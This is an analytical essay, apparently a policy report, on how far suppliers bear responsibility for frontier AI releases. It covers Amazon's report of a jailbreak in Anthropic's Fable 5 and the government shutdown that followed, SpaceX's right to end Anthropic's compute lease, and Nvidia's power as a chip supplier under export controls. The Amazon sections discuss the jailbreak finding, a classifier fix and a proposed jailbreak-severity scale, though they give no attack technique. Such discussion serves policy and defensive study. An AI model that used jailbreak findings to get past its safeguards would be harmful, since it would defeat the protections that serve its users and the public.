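Despite their different tones, both accounts have officials asking for a withdrawal and Amodei answering that the finding was narrow. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic got and how bad the weakness was. Officials may have been talking to Anthropic since Thursday night, and the company may have learned only on Friday afternoon that they were serious enough to set a deadline.

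Sacks's best argument was about consistency. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added. He found it hard to see how a jailbreak of such a model could not be serious. But a jailbreak can unlock a small part of a model's capabilities without unlocking the dangerous ones.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing software vulnerabilities, concluded that this was such a case. Anthropic had privately sent her the report for an opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that it showed the kind of ordinary defensive work that every capable model needs to support. She said she was apparently the only outside expert who had read it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls,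 but most of them probably relied on accounts like hers.

Anthropic picked Moussouris, so she was not a neutral choice. She said the company was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). An official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

Anthropic's later comparison, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. The weakness was probably minor, although this evidence comes from Anthropic testing its own product. The results are specific enough for a government laboratory to check, and the administration's public case rested on Mythos's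 general capabilities rather than on a competing test.

Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not determine the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. This evidence is too weak to justify the order in hindsight, but officials who believed the claim would have felt much more urgency.

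### Reports of other callers

Amazon may not have been the only company to contact senior officials. Axios reported that at least five others did so on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Decoder's report relied on Axios, so it adds no independent support. A person who spoke to Reuters described Jassy as one of several tech leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). GeekWire also called him one of the tech leaders who had been in touch with officials.

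Other companies probably did call the government, but the figure of five comes from one outlet. None of these reports identifies the companies or describes what they told the government. They may have found problems of their own or passed on what they had heard about Amazon's findings. Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak. If that is right, the other calls added pressure and perhaps credibility, but little new technical evidence.

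It would help to know who the five companies were, because banks worried about their own security would have different motives from companies that sell competing models.

### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored its own services first and said access through AWS, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

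The model returned with an extra classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about the fix, but right that it would have a downside.

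Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported a broader form of the same worry among security experts, who feared that developers would start removing useful capabilities from their models to avoid punishment. People who had no part in the dispute would then lose those capabilities.

Anthropic also made promises that will affect later releases. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad launch. And it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things:

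- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first of these, if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score higher on the last, because Anthropic had described the technique as relatively simple. A scale like this would have given Jassy and Bessent a more useful question to discuss than whether a jailbreak existed. Helping to write the standard also gives Amazon more lasting influence than one phone call, because developers may use it when deciding whether to keep a model online.

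### Whom to warn first

Amazon had good reason to report the weakness it found in the model. It was selling the model through its own cloud, it had the expertise to understand the problem, and reporting it took little effort. Whatever the law requires, a supplier in that position should at least tell the developer, because the developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about.

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling anyone else. This lets the maker check the claim and makes attackers less likely to hear about the flaw while it is still open. Amazon seems to have told Anthropic privately first, but Anthropic had only about two days to respond, whereas software makers often get weeks or months.

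There are decent arguments for moving faster with a frontier model. A developer needs less time to change the safeguards on a hosted model because customers don't have to install an update. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Telling the government about a flaw privately is also different from publishing it. If officials really had asked Amazon what it thought of the model, Amazon would have struggled to justify withholding what its researchers had just found.

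I don't think any of this made the treasury secretary the right person to hear it first.

 

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical office in the Commerce Department, tests models and could have compared Fable 5 with its rivals before anyone set a deadline. The clearinghouse under the executive order might eventually have done this too, but it did not exist yet. A supplier that takes a claim to the government should preferably take it to people who can check it, and should include the developer's reply.

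A broad duty to report jailbreaks to the government would produce a great many trivial reports, because every model has some jailbreaks. Limiting the duty to severe ones would avoid this. A reporting duty might also lead developers to stop giving early access to suppliers that could report them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress similarly warned, in Nolan's article, that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

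If Amazon had told only Anthropic about the weakness and attackers had then used it, it would be hard to hold Amazon responsible for the damage, because the attackers would have gained little that they couldn't get from other models. But if the weakness had been severe, Anthropic had refused to act, and Amazon had kept selling the model without telling anyone else, Amazon would have knowingly helped to spread the danger. It would then have been partly responsible for the harm, even though it had no power over Anthropic's decision.

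Amazon could have judged the severity at least roughly. Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers also tried their requests on Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, so they had something to compare Fable 5 with. It is not publicly known whether Jassy mentioned any such comparison to Bessent.

### Amazon's conflict of interest

Amazon sells models that compete with Claude, so it could gain customers from a shutdown. Some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched", an engineer told Herrera and Nolan. But Amazon had far more money at stake in Anthropic's success. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it between $13.5 billion and $16 billion on paper, based on the estimates of its stake. Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. It suggested, as the charitable reading, that Amazon was genuinely unnerved by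 what it had seen.

The charitable reading of Amazon's warning is more convincing than sabotage. Amazon had other interests, such as good relations with a government that buys its cloud services and the security of the cloud itself. Those interests could have made it keen to speak up without any wish to hurt Anthropic.

For most suppliers, the larger danger is that a conflict of interest keeps them quiet. A company that expects $110 billion from a customer has a strong reason to overlook that customer's faults. A rule that treated every warning from an investor or rival as suspect would give it another reason to stay quiet. It seems better to let such companies report but require them to declare their interests. They could also put the technical claim in writing and send the developer a copy so that it can respond. Officials presumably knew that Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but they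 may have taken this as a reason to trust the warning without asking what else Amazon stood to gain or lose.

### Amazon's share and the government's

Amazon's information was one cause of the shutdown. But Hart and Honoré, whose work Thompson drew on, also held that a later person's free and deliberate act usually breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. The government's order was such an act, because officials had a day to examine the report, could consult their own experts, and could not be forced by Amazon to sign the order.

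The government also had milder options, such as giving Anthropic a week to train a new classifier or exempting Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. Instead, it chose a measure that covered every foreign national and took effect immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that the White House knew this would force both models offline for everyone. The government therefore bears most of the responsibility for the breadth and speed of the shutdown.

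Anthropic bears a smaller share of the responsibility. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the weakness or pause access. That claim suits the government, but Anthropic did produce a fix in under three weeks and could perhaps have offered one on the Friday. However, it had little time and, by its own account, few details about what officials wanted.

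Amazon is responsible for the quality of its warning. If Jassy exaggerated the finding, or left out that weaker models could do the same, Amazon shares the blame for a decision that relied on his account. Amazon is not to blame if he described the finding fairly, even though the response was excessive. He probably could not have predicted the order, which was unprecedented. But Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, which was a reason to choose his words carefully. Amazon later stepped back from the negotiations, although Anthropic says Amazon helped review the evidence. Amazon's public comment neither defended the order nor objected to it.

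Even without Amazon's warning, it seems fairly likely that the government would have placed some restriction on Mythos-class models in the summer of 2026. The National Security Agency already wanted controls, and other companies were apparently calling as well. The warning probably changed the timing and the stated reason, since without it officials would have had no recent jailbreak to cite on 12 June.

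If its contract allowed, Amazon could also have acted on its concerns without involving the government, by pausing sales of Fable 5 on AWS while Anthropic looked into the report. Customers could still have bought the model from Anthropic or through another cloud, so a pause would have done little to stop a determined attacker. But Amazon would have been deciding only about its own service, and customers elsewhere would have kept their access.

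## SpaceX's right to end Anthropic's compute lease

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rents Anthropic a large share of the computing power behind Claude. From early 2027, SpaceX can give notice to end the lease without stating a reason. Musk has also claimed a right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and develops the Grok models, so, like Amazon, it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

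### The lease

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, Amodei said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had computing power to spare at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which was built to train Grok and reportedly used less than half of its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which had more than 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 Nvidia chips, but it did not give a price or end date.

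SpaceX disclosed the terms two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party could end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to the passage of the filing quoted by Willison (2026). The same day, Anthropic said it would also use Colossus II, a newer site. News reports valued the deal at nearly $45 billion, but Musk objected that it was really a 180-day lease. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, and said SpaceX might need the computers back. SpaceX's final prospectus in June resolved most of the difference between the two descriptions. Neither side could give notice for the first three months, so the lease would last at least about 180 days. By then it covered about 325,000 chips.

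The two companies kept changing the deal until October. Anthropic described the new terms in its registration statement, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing its shares. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The monthly bill would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either side can still use the 90-day exit, but only after initial periods end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, as Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) points out, and Anthropic will reach it only if neither side leaves early.

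Because Anthropic gave only the months, the earliest possible exit dates are approximate. Infobae puts them at the end of April and the end of June 2027, assuming each initial period runs to the end of its month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, puts them at early April and the end of May. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have ended the lease by early November 2026, so the amendments gave Anthropic at least five more months of certainty. By 17 November, Infobae had found no report of either side giving notice.

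### The "harm humanity" condition

Musk had called Anthropic "evil" in February. In May he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with its senior staff the week before, to understand how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. After that he was "ok leasing Colossus 1". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the general policy he then announced. SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies that were taking the right steps, but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

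It is not publicly known whether the contract contains this condition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that it was missing from the press release and that nobody could tell whether it was in the contract. The terms Cape Fear Advisors lists from the two companies' filings cover capacity, price, duration and notice. However, a prospectus summary can omit terms, and SpaceX did not file the agreements with its prospectus.

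In May, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic compute contracts, which would normally have made at least part of their text public. SpaceX answered that these were ordinary business contracts and that it did not substantially depend on them. It said either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX therefore used its right to end the contracts as a reason for not publishing them. Without their text, nobody outside the two companies can check what Musk said about them.

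If the lease does contain a clause about harm, it matters most before the notice periods open in January or March 2027. Until then, SpaceX cannot end the lease at will, and the clause might be its only way to do so apart from an ordinary breach by Anthropic. After that, the clause would add little beyond a stated reason and perhaps a faster exit.

### Two ways to take the computers back

| | The "harm humanity" condition | The termination right |
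|---|---|---|
| Public source | Musk's post on X | Both companies' securities filings |
| Who judges | Presumably Musk | Either company, for itself |
| Standard | AI "actions that harm humanity", with no definition | None |
| Speed | Unstated | 90 days from written notice, once the initial period has ended |
| Effect on a model already released | Less capacity to run it, possibly at once | Less capacity to run it, three months later |

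Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Within three months, Musk went from calling the company "evil" to being impressed by it. He seems to have based his new opinion on meeting its staff, from which he could learn something about their intentions but not much about what the next model can do. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the wording of the provision mattered less than who was running it. He gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years.

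The condition is also very hard to apply. Read literally, it covers only catastrophes. A Claude model that helped a criminal rob a bank would harm the bank and its customers, but probably not humanity. The condition applies only once the AI has acted, when Anthropic has already made its release decision and the damage has at least begun. To influence releases, a condition would have to refer to something people can observe earlier, such as a failed safety test or a missing safeguard.

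The termination right avoids the problem of definition because SpaceX doesn't have to prove anything. It could end the lease over a safety worry that it could never establish in court. But it could also end the lease because it wanted the chips for Grok and cite safety as the reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

Ending the lease with ninety days' notice is far too slow to stop a dangerous model. If SpaceX had given notice on the day Claude Fable 5 launched, the computers would still have been running when the model became available again about three weeks later.

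Neither power lets SpaceX choose which model Anthropic stops running. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026). If Anthropic lost the Memphis sites, it could move its newest model to Amazon's or Google's data centres and limit use of its other services instead. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, when it first got the capacity. Losing that capacity would probably mean tighter limits for paying customers, including many who did not use the model that caused the concern.

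The threat of termination could work much faster than termination itself. A company selling shares to the public would not want to announce that it was about to lose a major supplier, so Anthropic might agree to delay or restrict a model within days of a private warning from SpaceX. Microsoft got good terms from OpenAI by holding a veto it never used, and SpaceX could use its termination right in a similar way, though there is no public evidence that it has tried.

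### How much capacity is at stake

Anthropic's published figures don't give its total computing capacity, so outsiders can't calculate SpaceX's share directly, but spending gives a rough idea. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic did not name the supplier. But SpaceX's largest customer paid it about $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter.

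If these are the same $5 billion, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing. Its share of the capacity would be smaller, because Anthropic said that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, for example, SpaceX would have supplied about a third of the total capacity. Its share may well have grown since then, because at full delivery the lease will cost $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing that summer.

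Replacing that much capacity would be difficult in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has about $214 billion of commitments that one side can still end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting permits. It expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, so most of the capacity will probably come later too. SpaceX cited a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity" to show the SEC how easily it could find another tenant, and the same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to find another provider. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Those plans may keep Claude running, but they seem unlikely to replace a third of its capacity in 90 days without customers noticing.

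SpaceX has a lot of power over how much people can use Claude, at least for part of 2027, but much less over whether a particular model is available at all.

### Musk's assurance and the cost of leaving

In July 2026, the day after SpaceX launched Grok 4.5, people on X speculated that SpaceX might end Anthropic's lease to hurt a rival. Musk replied that he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’* (2026). He pointed to his companies' record of helping competitors, such as launching their satellites on fair terms. In May he had promised a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the computers.

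The July assurance can be reconciled with the "harm humanity" condition. Musk was answering a question about commercial retaliation, and he may have taken it for granted that a catastrophe would be different. But he stated no exception. To stop a dangerous model quickly, SpaceX would have to remove capacity before Anthropic could replace it, which would hurt Anthropic badly. Taken at face value, the two posts leave it unclear what SpaceX would do in an emergency. Both are only posts on X, so it would be unwise for Anthropic to rely on the assurance or for the public to rely on the condition.

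SpaceX also has a financial incentive to keep the lease. The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other tenants, but it had a reason to play down its dependence, because it would have had to file a contract it substantially depended on. In August, Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to *The New York Times*. On 18 November he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is almost six times SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September. Anthropic has signed no such deal, but a company hoping for one has a strong incentive not to find that its customer is harming humanity.

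Anthropic might end the lease itself. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because the lease is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. SpaceX would then lose whatever influence the lease gives it, and neither company would need to give safety as a reason.

### From a reserved power to a duty

If SpaceX claims the power to stop Anthropic's AI from harming people, it arguably has a duty to use it. The best reason is that Musk claimed this power for other people's benefit. SpaceX negotiated its separate right to a 90-day exit for its own benefit, so it can leave that right unused for any reason. If Claude did something that clearly met Musk's description and SpaceX kept collecting rent, the company could hardly argue that its customers' AI was not its responsibility. It also could not claim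 to be unaware of the general danger, since Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its registration statement, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported.

A claim like Musk's could also do harm by leading officials to watch Anthropic less closely, if they believed SpaceX was ready to step in. This argument is weak in practice, though, because Willison and Roytburg both treated the post as a risk to Anthropic, and neither suggested that it made anyone safer.

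In American court cases about building sites, a company that hires a contractor can be liable for injuries if it keeps control over how the work is done, but a general right to stop the work is usually not enough. By that reasoning, SpaceX's right to end the lease would not make it responsible for how Anthropic tests and releases its models. If SpaceX started to set conditions for those tests, its position would be much closer to that of a company that controls how its contractor works.

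The main objection to the duty is that suppliers would respond by disclaiming all oversight. The next supplier could easily avoid making a statement like Musk's post. If only companies that reserve a power to prevent harm had to use it, their lawyers would replace every safety clause with a right to terminate without cause and a disclaimer of responsibility for what the customer does. Suppliers would keep the same power without having promised to use it to prevent harm.

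This objection seems right against a duty based on what the supplier has claimed. It is weaker against a duty based on what the supplier knows and can do, because deleting a post doesn't change who runs the data centre. But suppliers could avoid that duty too. According to Infobae, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A duty that applied only to suppliers free to leave would fall on SpaceX and barely affect the other three, and it would reward any supplier that signed away its ability to stop. Only a law that overrides such contracts could prevent this.

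A duty to shut off the computers would also be dangerous because SpaceX, a competitor, would be deciding when to disrupt Anthropic's customers. It would be more sensible to expect SpaceX, like Amazon, to warn Anthropic first and then officials who can test the claim. SpaceX can give both warnings during the non-cancellable periods without breaking Musk's promise to Anthropic. Withdrawing the computers would make sense only if the danger were severe and both Anthropic and the government had failed to respond. If SpaceX said nothing and kept supplying computers for the model, it would share responsibility, as Amazon would have, whether or not Musk had posted about it.

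## Nvidia as chip supplier and shareholder

Nvidia has more than half of the market for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). After selling a chip, Nvidia usually can't see which model runs on it or switch the chip off, whereas a cloud company such as Amazon or SpaceX supplies computing power continuously and can cut it off. Nvidia's influence comes before the sale, when it decides who gets chips, how soon and on what credit. It also owns shares in several of the developers that depend on its chips.

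### Supply and credit

Nvidia often sells its chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer, perhaps months before the developer has a model to release. To prevent a particular model's release, Nvidia would usually have to withhold chips before anyone knew what the model could do.

However, Nvidia's customers return for each new generation of chips, and Nvidia can decide who gets it first. In January 2026 it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia invests an additional $2 billion in CoreWeave* (2026) reported that CoreWeave would be among the first to receive new Nvidia products and that Nvidia would help it buy land and power. Nvidia had already agreed to buy more than $6 billion of services from CoreWeave.

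Nvidia also helps customers borrow. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* describes a typical deal. Investors set up a company that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to an AI developer. If the developer stops paying, the company leases the chips to somebody else or sells them to repay the debt. The chip maker guarantees any remaining shortfall, which attracts more lenders and lowers the cost of borrowing. Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25% of a deal.

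Nvidia could delay a developer's next data centre or make it more expensive by refusing a guarantee. But after giving a guarantee, Nvidia could lose money if the developer's income falls, for example because the developer withdraws a popular model.

Nvidia has resisted letting Congress choose its customers. In 2025 it led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the most advanced chips should go to US companies. A January 2026 government rule limits a chip maker's shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half of what it ships for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Within such limits, Nvidia still has a lot of freedom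 to decide which developers can expand quickly.

### Shares in competing developers

Nvidia has reduced its planned financial support for OpenAI. In early 2026, it replaced a $100 billion letter of intent with a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI is also an early customer for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026) reports that in August Nvidia cut its backstop for OpenAI, a promise of financial support if needed, from $250 billion to under $120 billion. Nvidia's disclosures that week showed that it also owned part of SpaceX.

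In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. As part of the partnership, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, powered by Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO*. Some of Nvidia's money would therefore return to it as chip sales.

A year later, Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price if Anthropic went public. At the top of the price range, Anthropic would be worth $1.4 trillion, so this purchase would give Nvidia about 0.7% of the company. Like Amazon, Nvidia could decide little by voting, but its support mattered to other investors. When Huang briefly left his job that month, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence warned that any delay or cut to Nvidia's purchase "could weaken an important signal of support" for the listing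 price, Hindustan Times reported.

The published accounts of these investments don't mention a board seat or a right to approve releases, or describe the voting rights of Nvidia's OpenAI shares. They also don't show Nvidia making its chips or money conditional on how OpenAI or Anthropic tests, restricts or releases a model. The full contracts may contain undisclosed terms. The nearest thing to an exception is a joint grant from Nvidia and the US government to Ai2, a nonprofit, to develop open models.

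Nvidia attaches conditions to some sales. In December 2026 it announced that neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. This condition covers where the chips are and not which models run on them, but it makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that a chip seller can't impose any terms on its customers.

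### Hugging Face

Nvidia will come much closer to release decisions if it buys Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It agreed in September 2026 to pay about $12.9 billion, including about $1 billion in equity to retain staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Regulators still have to approve it.

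Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Huang has promised that the site will keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

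As the owner, Nvidia could find out which models the site hosts, receive complaints about them and remove them. Removing a model wouldn't recall downloaded copies, and the developer could post it elsewhere. But if Nvidia kept distributing a model after a credible report of severe danger, that would be its own decision, much as putting GPT-4 into Bing in India was Microsoft's. Nvidia also publishes models on the site and Huang campaigns for open weights, so it would need to apply the same removal rules to its own models as to its competitors'.

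### What chip sellers must find out

US export controls already make chip sellers responsible for some of what their customers do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. The BIS *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains when these controls cover the training of AI models.

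A seller may need a licence if it has "knowledge" that a foreign cloud company will use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose. The same can apply when a cloud company passes on chips it already owns, or when an American helps with the training. Violators risk civil or criminal penalties.

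Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. Sellers also may not "self-blind" by avoiding information so that they can claim ignorance.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs, which amount to the following:

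- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received far more afterwards.
- The customer gives only a home address for a large order, shares or nearly shares an address with a blacklisted party, or has an address in a country that requires a licence.
- The supposed user has no premises of its own, only something like a law office, virtual office or shipping company.
- The company has little presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions.
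- The seller can't establish where the chips will go or where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.
- The recipient is in a business that doesn't normally need large numbers of chips.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.
- A cloud company can't confirm that its users don't have headquarters in China.

BIS also tells sellers to check a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation, obtain a signed statement of how it will use the chips, and look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. It recommends site visits or independent audits.

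### Remote access and chip location

Under these controls, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim rule to close this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries. The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

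The seller must ask who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule more strictly, saying that a seller who gets no answer is presumed to know of a violation. A data centre that starts serving such customers after the sale needs its own licence, and the seller must tell it about this requirement in advance.

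The rule already affects one part of releasing a model, which is deciding who may have it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. But BIS also used the rule to abolish an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

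The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers. Congress has not passed that bill, so WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Eastland reported that congressional leaders cleared it and the Chip Security Act in December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Neither was law at that point.

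The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to forbidden places. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department a year to do so. The department could choose between methods such as on-site audits and signals that reveal a chip's location, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (Asianet Newsable).

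The industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later makes the account easier to believe.

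Nvidia would learn very little about a model from the location of the chip running it. It would still be unable to stop a release, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not require a way to disable chips remotely, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

### Extending the knowledge standard to releases

Congress could apply the same standard to release decisions. A chip seller would then need permission to supply a developer if the seller knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the developer would release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

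This is worth considering because computing power is so scarce that losing access to Nvidia's newest chips would probably slow Anthropic down. It wouldn't stop Anthropic altogether, because the company also uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, has agreed to add Google's, and is designing its own.

Nvidia couldn't judge a model that doesn't exist yet, but because it deals with the same developers repeatedly, it could also look at how a developer handled its last few releases before supplying the next generation of chips. The ban on self-blinding would address the worry that suppliers with new duties would try to learn as little as possible.

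A seller can check all of BIS's warning signs by looking into a customer's address, owners, business or users. Judging a release would be harder for Nvidia because it would need the developer's test results and the expertise to interpret them. Even after Amazon tested Claude Fable 5 itself, there was a serious dispute over whether the weakness it found mattered. Even what Nvidia knows about where its chips go is disputed. Before the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about what he knew of chips reaching China.

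Nvidia is also too far from release decisions to target a single release by withholding chips. Doing so would affect all of a developer's work and, if the developer rents from a cloud company, that company's other customers. When the government wanted Fable 5 offline, it dealt directly with Anthropic, which was much faster than restricting the company's future chip supply would have been.

Another problem is who would give permission. An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, where a public official decides. The United States has no such office for model releases, so Nvidia would in effect issue the licences itself. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, publishes its own models and may soon own Hugging Face. A developer that lost its place in the queue for chips would struggle to prove whether Nvidia had acted out of caution or to protect an investment.

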